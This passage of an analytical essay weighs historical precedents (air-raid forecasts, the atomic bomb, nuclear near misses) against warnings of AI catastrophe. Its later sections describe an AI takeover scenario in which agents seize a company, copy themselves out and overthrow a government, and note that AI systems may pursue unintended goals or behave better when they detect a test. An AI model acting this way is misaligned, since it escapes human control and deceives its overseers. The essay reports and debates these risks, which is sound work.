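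The recombinant DNA record is therefore good evidence that biologists can overestimate an untested danger, but it does little to show that mirror bacteria would be safe. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that mirror bacteria could spread out of control might reasonably lower it to, say, 5 per cent after learning how the fears of 1974 turned out. Those fears faded because the host could not survive and the defences worked, and both would have to be true of mirror bacteria before the estimate could fall much further.

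A 5 per cent chance would still be far too high for an organism with so little use. Stopping recombinant DNA research for good would have meant giving up insulin from bacteria and much of modern biology. By contrast, Adamala and colleagues point out that chemists can already make mirror molecules for medicine without a living cell. The precedent does support continuing that work, because mirror molecules cannot reproduce. Researchers can test them one at a time and tighten or relax the rules as they learn, as NIH did with K-12.

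## Air raids, the atomic bomb and the years without nuclear war

Nobody can test how bad a nuclear war would be, so, as with mirror bacteria, people have to judge the danger from other evidence, much of it historical. In the 1930s British experts expected air raids to kill hundreds of thousands of people within weeks, and they were badly wrong. Soon after Hiroshima, sceptics argued that people were overrating the atomic bomb in the same way. Others now take comfort from the 81 years since August 1945, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon in war.

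### The forecast of 600,000 deaths

In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". Officials had to turn this fear into estimates of how many hospital beds and coffins would be needed. The opening chapters of *Problems of Social Policy* (Titmuss, 1950), the official history of Britain's wartime social services, describe their method.

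German aeroplanes had raided London eighteen times in 1917–18. The Air Staff divided the casualties from the sixteen night raids by the weight of bombs, which gave 52 people killed or injured per ton. It rounded this to fifty and assumed that a third of the casualties would die. In 1937 a government committee considered a sixty-day attack. At about 600 tons a day, fifty casualties per ton comes to 1.8 million (600 × 60 × 50), and the committee expected 600,000 deaths and 1.2 million injuries. The Home Office planned mass burials in lime because it could not afford the timber for coffins.

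The chapter *Arithmetic of Stress* compares such estimates with what happened.

| | Estimate before the war | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in a fortnight | Under 10,000 tons from aircraft in the whole war |
| Killed or injured per ton | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Psychiatric cases | 3–4 million in six months | No rise in patients at hospitals and clinics |
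| People made homeless | Largely overlooked | About 2.25 million by June 1941 |

The figure of fifty casualties per ton came from very little data. The night raids had dropped about 21 tons in total, and two of them caused more than 40 per cent of the casualties. The 1,088 casualties included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush for a shelter. Another official history put the weight of bombs at about 24.5 tons. Correcting only these errors gives (1,088 − 130 − 28) ÷ 24.5, or 38 casualties per ton. By 1937 most senior officials who used the figure of fifty did not know where it came from.

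The Spanish Civil War seemed to confirm it. In March 1938, raids on Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties with 42 tons of bombs, so the Home Office raised its estimate to 72 casualties per ton. About six months after adopting this figure, the Home Office received records covering nearly the whole war, which showed that 730 tons of bombs had caused only 17 casualties per ton. British cities later experienced almost exactly that rate. Titmuss could not establish whether the new figure had reached everyone who needed it. The earlier estimate reflected a selection effect, because officials had treated a few exceptionally deadly raids as typical.

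Precautions may also have saved many lives, which would explain part of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. But in November 1940 six out of ten Londoners were still sleeping at home. After studying raids on south London that December, the Ministry of Home Security estimated that full use of nearby shelters would have halved deaths and serious injuries among people exposed to medium-sized bombs. According to a review in the New Statesman (2013), the historian Richard Overy also concluded that many people died needlessly because they refused to take shelter, partly through official incompetence. Shelters therefore mattered, but they can't account for a forecast that was ten times too high.

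### Why morale did not break

In 1938 a group of eminent London psychiatrists warned the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. The head of London's police asked for 17,000 soldiers to help control the crowds that would flee the city.

Titmuss's chapter on mental health, *Argument of Strain*, reports that hospitals and clinics saw fewer patients with neurotic illnesses during the raids, and that suicides fell. Psychiatrists linked only about 3 per cent of 28,000 clinic cases from 1940–42 to air raids. Absence from work depended mainly on damage to houses. A worker whose home was beyond repair missed about six days, which is not long given the need to find somewhere else to live.

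The psychiatrists had reasoned from soldiers who broke down in the First World War, and assumed that civilians would do worse because they lacked military discipline. Titmuss tentatively suggests that civilians had advantages soldiers did not. They could stay with their families, go on with their usual work and leave the city for a night's sleep if the strain became too great. If he is right, the evacuation scheme and the shelters helped even people who never used them, because those people knew they could.

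Clinic records may have missed some of the harm. According to *The Psychologist*, Tom Harrisson, a founder of the social research group Mass-Observation, claimed in April 1941 that traumatised people were taking to their beds instead of seeing a doctor. A later study, *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, found little evidence that admissions for mental illness had risen appreciably, but left open whether more people had suffered physical symptoms caused by stress. Hidden illness of this kind is plausible, but millions of breakdowns would have left the factories without workers, which did not happen.

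The forecast was therefore mostly a false alarm for Britain, but not for every country. Allied bombing later killed several hundred thousand German civilians, and one night's raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed around 100,000 people. The British experts had overestimated what the bombers of 1939 could do in two months, but enough bombs could kill on the scale they feared.

### The argument that every weapon meets a defence

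In the autumn of 1945 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, wrote to President Truman that the atomic bomb was a qualitative change in warfare, not a quantitative one. The letter appears in The National Archives' *‘Only a bold course can save civilisation’*. Many military men disagreed. In October Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific, said that people had always devised a defence against a new weapon. Truman told Congress much the same later that month.

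Alexander de Seversky was an aircraft designer and well-known advocate of air power. After visiting Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he argued in *Atomic Bomb Hysteria*, a 1946 *Reader's Digest* article, that Hiroshima had burned because its buildings were flimsy and wooden. He thought the same bomb would have killed no more people in New York or Chicago than one large conventional bomb.

*The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), written by a group at Yale, gave the most careful reply. Bernard Brodie, who wrote the chapters on warfare, first disputed the history. After five centuries nobody had found a complete defence against hand-held guns. Submarines sank 23 million tons of shipping in the Second World War, although Britain had thought that sonar and depth charges would defeat them. Brodie observed that people call something an answer to a weapon when it only reduces the damage.

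Before the atomic bomb, defences only had to reduce the damage, because cities could absorb the rest. On 28 August 1944 Germany sent 101 flying bombs towards England, and the defenders shot down 97 of them. The four that reached London did limited harm. If those four had been atomic bombs, stopping 96 per cent of the attack would not have saved the city. Unlike most people who say that this time is different, Brodie identified the adaptation behind Nimitz's precedent and showed why it would not work against the new weapon.

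Physics partly supported the sceptics. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows only with the cube root of its energy, so the area destroyed grows with the two-thirds power. One bomb with the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT therefore flattens about as much as 740 one-ton bombs (20,000^⅔), not 20,000. De Seversky's comparison was still badly wrong, because the largest conventional bombs of the war weighed about ten tons, and by the same rule an atomic bomb would flatten an area at least 160 times as large.

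Some air force officers pointed out that ordinary bombers could have destroyed Hiroshima in two days. Brodie agreed but replied that this would have taken at least 500 flights, and that 500 aircraft carrying atomic bombs could destroy 500 such cities in the same time.

In *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) concluded that armed forces needed a different purpose. Until then they had existed mainly to win wars, but he wrote of the American military establishment that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." No victory would be worth having if the loser could still destroy the winner's cities, so a country's best protection was the ability to retaliate after an attack. The retaliation did not have to be certain, as long as the attacker thought it likely.

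### Blackett's estimate and how it dated

The best case on the other side came from Patrick Blackett, a British physicist who had advised the armed forces during the war and won a Nobel prize in 1948. In his book of that year, published in America as *Fear, War, and the Bomb*, he argued from the bombing of Germany, where the Allies had dropped more than a million tons of bombs without causing a decisive collapse in morale or production. Blackett equated one atomic bomb with 2,000 tons of ordinary explosive, according to a review by the physicist Fowler (1949), in *P.M.S. Blackett*. On that basis it would take about 500 atomic bombs to match what Germany had withstood, and the Soviet Union was much larger.

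In a passage quoted by Hansen (1949), Blackett accepted that an atomic attack could begin a war, but expected "million-strong land armies" to fight on across Europe and Asia. The Spectator (1948) summarised his political argument as being that if the bomb was not an altogether different kind of weapon, it did not need drastically new political treatment.

Others disagreed with Blackett. Fowler found it hard to believe that atomic bombing would not be far more effective than the raids on Germany. Torrey, who had helped write the American bombing survey on which Blackett relied, thought the survey supported quite different conclusions. In a letter to *Physics Today* in April 1949, he noted that Blackett thought a decisive attack on the Soviet Union would take thousands of bombs, while the *New York Times* reporter William Laurence thought fifty would be enough.

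The main weakness in Blackett's comparison was the difference in time scale. The Allies dropped the million tons of bombs over several years, during which Germany dispersed factories, repaired railways and moved people out of the cities. Brodie had argued that the atomic bomb's essential effect was to compress such destruction into a few days. A country that lost most of its cities in a week would have little left to make repairs with.

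Blackett was, however, closer to the truth than his critics about the weapons of 1948. The United States had only about fifty atomic bombs that summer. In May 1949 a secret military committee led by General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 bombs on seventy Soviet cities. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender.

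One of three developments that then made his estimate obsolete was the growth in the number of bombs. The American stockpile had passed 18,000 by 1960, and the Soviet Union, which had tested its own bomb in August 1949, was building a large stockpile too.

Another was the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, causing a much larger explosion. The first full test, in November 1952, released as much energy as about 10 million tons of TNT, or 500 times as much as a 20,000-ton bomb. By the two-thirds rule, it could flatten about 63 times the area. If an atomic bomb did as much damage as 2,000 tons of ordinary bombs, a hydrogen bomb would do as much as about 126,000 tons, and eight of them would match the whole campaign against Germany. The calculation leaves out radioactive fallout, which spread far beyond the blast when the United States tested a still larger bomb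 in 1954.

The third was the long-range missile. In 1946 Brodie thought that accurate rockets with a range of thousands of miles were still far off, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1957. Missiles could travel between continents in about half an hour, and nobody had a reliable defence against them. Missile submarines were hard to find, which made it even harder to prevent retaliation by striking first. Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie Wonkathon* (2012) notes that Brodie had foreseen such missiles without dwelling on them, and that he returned to the subject in a 1959 book.

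*Implications of Nuclear weapons in total war* (1957), a RAND Corporation paper, observed that the Second World War had provided enough experience for a proper theory of air power, but that the atomic bomb then changed everything. Blackett's view had also changed. By 1956 he thought global war was most unlikely because each side feared the other's retaliation, according to The Spectator (1956), which was close to what Brodie had hoped for ten years earlier. The precedent of overrated bombers was a fair guide to a few dozen atomic bombs carried by aircraft. It failed because engineers kept improving the technology, which is also why the salesman was wrong that farms would always need horses.

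### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

If mutual fear makes nuclear war unlikely, the record since 1945 should give some indication of how unlikely. The simplest method is to assume that the risk is the same every year and that the years are independent. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without nuclear war | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
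|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |

The years without nuclear war are strong evidence against a yearly risk of 3 per cent or more, but they barely help to distinguish a risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent. Someone who initially thought those two equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of only 68 per cent (0.92 ÷ 1.36). If the yearly risk stays constant, the chance of nuclear war over the next century is about 10 per cent at the lower figure and 63 per cent at the higher.

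The usual way to turn such a record into a single estimate is Laplace's rule of succession. After *n* years without an event, the rule gives a chance of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2) that one will occur in the next year. For 81 years this is 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent. The rule also implies roughly even odds of another 81 years without an event.

A different calculation puts an upper limit on the yearly risk. If the risk were 3.6 per cent a year, a record this good would occur only 5 per cent of the time, so 3.6 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound. Lowering that bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 years without a nuclear war.

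Laplace's rule starts by assuming that every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, which would have meant a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war in the first year. Another common starting assumption gives more weight to very low and very high risks, and it halves the estimate to 0.6 per cent. There are too few data to show which assumption is better.

The estimate also depends on the starting date. Starting the count just after the two atomic attacks of August 1945 conveniently excludes them. Including them as one event would give one nuclear war in 82 years and raise Laplace's estimate to 2/84, or 2.4 per cent. But Japan could not retaliate, so the attacks are poor evidence about a war between two nuclear powers. Such a war has been possible only since 1949. Counting from then gives 77 years without one, an estimate of 1.3 per cent and an upper bound of 3.8 per cent.

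The assumption of constant risk is the least realistic. President Kennedy later put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Suppose that nuclear war had a one in three chance that year and no chance in any other. The world would then have had a 67 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war until now, and that record would be no help in estimating the risk in 2027. The record can be used to estimate an upper limit on the total past risk, but not how that risk was spread over time. The number of countries with nuclear weapons has risen from one in 1945 to nine now, so the past average may be a poor guide.

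### Near misses

A count of nuclear wars leaves out the occasions when one nearly began. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, and its exhausted crew could not tell whether war had started. According to one officer on board, the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Accounts differ on how close the captain came to firing.

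On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed no missiles. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

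In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Patricia Lewis and her colleagues at the think tank Chatham House argued that such cases were a sign of fragility, because individual judgement, often in breach of procedure, had repeatedly prevented disaster. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais replied in *On the Brink—Really?* (2017) that every alarm had ended safely because governments were cautious and because a single error was never enough to start a war.

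The B-59 incident is better evidence of fragility than the Petrov incident. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe it without radar confirmation, and the Soviet leadership would still have had to order a launch. B-59 had fewer checks, because its officers could not reach Moscow and had the weapon on board. However, even a nuclear torpedo fired at a ship might not have led to a general nuclear war.

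The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that more safeguards do not always mean more safety. On 28 October 1962, operators at an American radar station that had been hastily turned to watch Cuba reported a missile heading for Florida. Officers waited for an explosion, but none came. A satellite had appeared over the horizon just as someone was running a training tape of such an attack, so the extra surveillance had itself produced the false warning.

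The absence of nuclear war can rule out only the most alarming view of these incidents. If there were ten, each with an even chance of ending in nuclear war, the world would escape all ten about one time in a thousand. It would escape all ten 35 per cent of the time if each had a 10 per cent chance, and 90 per cent of the time if each had a 1 per cent chance. Tertrais is right that repeated escapes are some evidence that safeguards work, but they are also compatible with an unacceptably high chance of disaster. Estimating that chance more precisely requires examining how many checks remained in each incident.

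### Whether survivors can trust their record

A more basic objection to drawing comfort from survival is that nobody would be left to look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone. In a 2010 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called these unobservable histories an "anthropic shadow" and argued that they make catastrophic risks look smaller than they are.

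For example, suppose asteroids strike half of 1,000 inhabited planets and kill everyone on 90 per cent of the planets they strike. That leaves survivors on 550 planets, of which 500 were never struck and 50 were. If the survivors pooled their records, they would find that asteroids had struck only 9 per cent of their planets (50 ÷ 550), although asteroids had struck 50 per cent of the original 1,000.

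Turchin (2022) extends this idea in *A Pin and a Balloon*, arguing that if our survival has hidden how often natural catastrophes occur, a catastrophe that would sterilise the Earth may be long overdue, and an unexpectedly small human action might set it off.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) rejects the claim that survival biases estimates of risk in this way. Thomas argues that although survivors always see a record free of extinction, being alive is itself evidence that the risk is low, and these two effects cancel out. Suppose that 1,000 planets face a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction and another 1,000 face a 3 per cent risk. After 81 years, about 922 of the safer planets still have inhabitants, compared with about 85 of the dangerous ones. Survivors who do not know which kind of planet they live on should therefore think the safer kind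 about eleven times as likely. The ordinary calculation, which compares the chance of surviving 81 years at each level of risk (92 per cent and 8 per cent), gives the same ratio.

A defender of the anthropic shadow could answer that survivors should take their own existence for granted, and would then expect to see a clean record whether the risk had been high or low. An example from the philosopher John Leslie makes this hard to accept. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose. Thomas's view seems right for the same reason, and if it is, Turchin's conclusion loses its main support.

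For nuclear war, the anthropic shadow would be small in any case, because even a very large nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would know that it had happened. Thomas's reply only restores the ordinary calculation, so it does not make the record any stronger than it was.

### The dispute over the long peace

A longer record might help if nuclear war is most likely to grow out of a conventional war between great powers. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argued that such wars have become much less likely. The great powers fought one another regularly for centuries but have not done so since the Korean War ended in 1953. Historians call this period the long peace. Pinker credits trade, democracy, international organisations and a growing revulsion against war.

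The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb disputed that the figures show a trend. In a 2016 paper, *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, they analysed wars from the past two thousand years. A few enormous wars account for a large share of the deaths and come at long, irregular intervals. An average taken over several quiet decades will therefore usually be too low, just as a homeowner who has never had a fire will underestimate the average cost of fires. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that seventy years without a great war were too few to show that anything had changed.

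How surprising the peace looks depends on which wars one counts. If great powers used to fight each other about once every twenty years, the chance of no such war in the 73 years since 1953 would be about 3 per cent. If one counts only wars as large as the two world wars, and assumes about two a century, the chance of none since 1945 would be about 20 per cent. Both rates are rough, but they help to explain why Pinker sees a striking change while Cirillo and Taleb see luck. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset examined wars between states since 1823 and calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be clearly distinguished from chance.

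Pinker replied to Taleb that he had never claimed a great war was impossible, and that his case rested on the causes of peace as well as on the counts. He also has a good point about the statistics, because a test that needs two centuries of data to detect a change will probably miss a real one after seventy years, just as the early studies of leaded petrol were likely to miss real harm. Cirillo and Taleb show that the numbers do not prove a trend, but they do not show that the risk has stayed the same.

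The causes of the long peace affect what it implies about nuclear war. If Brodie was right that great powers avoid war because they fear retaliation, wars between them may have become rarer while the worst possible war has become far larger. A peace of that kind would offer little reassurance about the next failure of deterrence. Pinker doubts that nuclear weapons explain much of the peace, because threats to use them are hard to believe in most disputes. Western European countries without nuclear weapons have also stopped fighting one another, as we would expect if he is right, though most have been under American nuclear protection throughout.

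## Warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe

The researcher Paul Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Nobody knows yet whether he is right, so people have to judge his warning on arguments and early evidence, as they once had to with the warnings about leaded petrol and recombinant DNA.

Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, later worked for the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, as people do now, with even a president unable to stop them. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. If companies develop AI as fast as they can,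 he puts the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip".

In an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk for the next year at about 10 per cent, and well above that if companies take no precautions that slow them down. He sees a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms "right now".

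These figures are roughly consistent, since a 50 per cent risk over three years works out at about 21 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. But they are one expert's judgement, and a year without a takeover would be only weak evidence against them. Someone who starts out thinking that yearly risks of 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent are equally likely should, after such a year, still give the higher figure a 47 per cent chance of being right (0.9 ÷ 1.899).

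### The steps to a takeover

The forecast depends on several things going wrong:

1. AI companies automate their own research and quickly reach superintelligence.
2. The new systems pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. People do not notice in time, or notice but cannot regain control.
4. Companies and governments do not stop, partly because a rival could steal the technology and carry on.
5. The systems are capable enough to take power.

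*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's scenario for the last step. In this scenario, a group of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

The second step rests on how companies train AI. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argued in Toronto that training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from wanting to help. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very probably pursue the wrong goals, and they expect human extinction as a result.

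Sceptics reply that the catastrophe requires all five steps to happen. If each had an independent 60 per cent chance, the chance of all five would be only about 8 per cent (0.6⁵). Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023) that AI is already harmful and becomes more so as it grows more sophisticated, but this does not really meet the objection. A better answer is that the steps are not independent. If companies reached superintelligence within months, people would have less time to notice a problem, and the system would be better able to take power. If the first step had a 60 per cent chance, and each later step had an 85 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 31 per cent (0.6 × 0.85⁴).

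People who warn of an AI catastrophe also use precedent. Bensinger and colleagues point out that once computers can do a task, they usually become far better at it than people. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match of the board game Go against the weakest human professionals to never losing one to the strongest. This is good evidence that human ability is not a limit for AI. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weaker evidence of how quickly AI would master politics or running a company.

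### LeCun's turbojets

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, makes the most developed argument from engineering history. He told the BBC, as TechSpot reported in 2023, that asking how to make advanced AI safe was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets did not exist yet, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. In a post quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he said AI would become safe the same way cars and aeroplanes did, through "a process of iterative refinement".

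In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said it would have been stupid to put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, so he does not mean that companies should release a dangerous machine and hope for the best. He also said that airliners took decades of careful engineering to become so safe. TIME's editors added a note on the human cost of the trial and error involved.

The first jet airliner, the British Comet, shows how the process works. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean, killing 35 people. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers made dozens of changes to address suspected causes, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the metal split, revealing the fault. Designers of later jets learned from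 it.

LeCun's argument is stronger than a list of old panics because he describes a process of adaptation that has worked many times. But that process needs failures that people can survive and study. With the Comet, the first repair failed, and engineers found the cause only after a second accident. They could learn from the accidents because they could examine the wreckage and ground the fleet, and because each accident killed dozens of people rather than all of humanity.

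The comparison with 1930 also assumed that human-level AI was a long way off. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun agreed with many safety researchers that nobody could fully control language models of the current kind, but he thought they were too weak to be a threat and that a different design would replace them. That reassurance gets weaker as these models become more capable. If companies reach superintelligence without changing the basic design, they will have done it with the kind of system he thought nobody could fully control.

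### Andreessen and the history of panics

The investor Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of the argument from past panics in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has caused a moral panic, citing the *Pessimists Archive* as evidence. His argument was more careful than the coffee thread that Scott Alexander criticised, because he accepted that some technologies have had bad results and that a panic can begin with a reasonable concern. He objected that panic exaggerates the concern and makes real problems harder to deal with.

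That archive collects only unjustified fears, so Andreessen's arguments about AI itself are better. He wrote that AI has no reason to want to kill anyone because it is not alive and did not evolve a drive to survive. He also asked people who warn of extinction what observation would prove them wrong and how anyone would know that danger was near.

However, a system does not have to be alive to do harm in pursuit of a goal, as some of the incidents of 2026 show. Andreessen's demand for a test is fair. People can check some of the steps toward a takeover separately, such as whether AI can do AI research unaided or deceive the people who supervise it, whereas waiting to see whether a takeover happens would be a useless test.

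Andreessen also attacked the critics' motives. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes him dividing them into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists". He counts among the opportunists executives who would profit from rules that keep out competitors. Some executives may have that motive, but Andreessen invests in AI companies and also gains when the public is calm about AI.

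### What OpenAI claimed about GPT-2

People who accuse AI companies of crying wolf often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Newspapers reported that the company thought it was too dangerous to release. Critics point out that GPT-2 was weak by later standards and that nothing terrible happened.

OpenAI's announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, said the company was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, and abusive or fake social media posts as possible misuses, but did not predict a catastrophe. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

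OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 when it announced the model in February 2019, and larger versions in May and August. By late August, two recent graduates had built their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

The warning about GPT-2 was probably a false alarm. People could use the full model freely from November and no wave of abuse followed, so the delay cannot have prevented one. The more general warning, that people would misuse such programs to deceive others, was correct but early. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its later models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience.

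The GPT-2 episode is therefore a reason to doubt a company that says its newest model will soon be widely misused. It is much weaker evidence against warnings of an AI takeover, because OpenAI did not predict one in 2019. People who cite the episode as a failed prediction of doom are relying on how headlines described OpenAI's warning.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general argument from precedent in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control without drastic new laws or scientific breakthroughs, and they expect it to change society over decades. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

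They distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, developing products, and people and firms choosing to use those products. A sudden advance in methods does not make the later stages equally fast. Electricity followed this pattern. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories gained little productivity from electric motors until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and working methods.

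If AI spreads in the same way, institutions will have time to find and correct problems. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They fear that drastic measures to stop superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They describe this future as the median outcome, not a certainty, and give no probabilities.

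By November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan put more emphasis on how fast AI was improving. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They want to reform such institutions rather than simply rely on them to slow AI's effects.

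This is the strongest argument from precedent because it accepts rapid technical progress and explains why the effects might still be slow. But slow adoption protects people mainly from dangers that grow with adoption. Clinical trials delay a new medicine because doctors have to wait for approval, whereas an AI system that escaped from a company would operate without approval. Christiano's scenario begins before the public has access to the system.

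Some bottlenecks would slow a hostile AI too, because it would need electricity and chips, and probably people or robots to do physical work. So Kapoor and colleagues could be right that intelligence alone does not bring power quickly, even if the rules that slow a drug company would not slow an escaped AI.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group of forecasters, disputes the claims that AI will spread slowly, that its progress faces strict speed limits, and that people can stay safe by controlling AI without first giving it the right goals. Another critic accepts that AI has so far affected the economy as a normal technology would, but thinks its abilities can emerge unexpectedly and make it dangerous in many new fields. That critic wants governments to restrict what companies can release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require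 Extraordinary Government Intervention* replies that such powers have serious drawbacks and that governments could do much to improve resilience without them. It concedes that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, which weakens the case for relying on it.

### Whether there would be a second attempt

LeCun and others expect small failures to teach people how to prevent large ones. In an interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, the AI researcher Rohin Shah said AI systems would probably have lesser failures before any that caused extinction, and that people would learn from them. He put the chance that things would go well by default at 90 per cent. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how suddenly AI might improve or how it might fail, so it is wiser to prepare for the worst case.

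The two positions are compatible if small failures come first but people learn too little from them. The engineers who repaired the Comet after the first crash were competent but still got the cause wrong. Airlines could recover from this mistake because they could learn from a second accident. After an AI takeover, people could not withdraw the system and try again.

AI also differs from an engine because it can mislead the people who inspect it. A crack in an engine remains when an engineer looks at it, but an AI system that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would. People then learn less from small failures, because they may see only the ones the system did not hide.

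A further difficulty is that if AI companies replace their models every few months, an investigation may explain a system that is already out of date. The Comet's basic design did not change while investigators studied it, so their findings still applied when they finished. Hinton adds in Field's report that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. This suggests that people may struggle to control a more intelligent AI, but the comparison is imperfect because nature has no examples of animals designing and testing the creature they hope to control.

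LeCun has said that companies would stop if AI turned out to be unsafe. A commenter on *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* observes that this is quite different from saying there is no threat, and that it implies somebody should measure the danger and companies need a reliable way to slow down. The commenter thinks the real disagreement is about how much warning people will get and whether companies such as Meta would stop.

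### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined this dispute in *Why They Disagree*, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many AI researchers have appeared. They used several AI models to break each guest's argument into premises and find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. They ignored any disagreement that would disappear if the two sides settled a more basic one. The table gives the results for arguments about AI and human extinction.

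| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

The remaining few per cent concern definitions. The two sides therefore mention current facts much more often than they disagree about them, and they disagree mostly about what AI will do and why. In the comparison of LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people cannot permanently control superintelligence, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could help people recover from a failure.

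LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagree about precedent. LeCun says that throughout history people have developed countermeasures to new technologies. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages from other AI systems the way spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy answers that people can recover from a breach of computer security but not from extinction. Bernard Brodie gave Admiral Nimitz a similar answer about the atomic bomb, saying that stopping most attacks is not enough if a single one can be ruinous.

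The study's podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and AI models classified the arguments, although two people who checked 200 of the extracted arguments had no reservations about 196 of them. Koçak and colleagues also do not judge whether any premise is true. But months of structured discussion between experts on the two sides, reported in Rosenberg and colleagues' *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), support the study's findings. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, which suggests that neither side had been missing an obvious fact that the other could supply.

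### What the nuclear comparison can support

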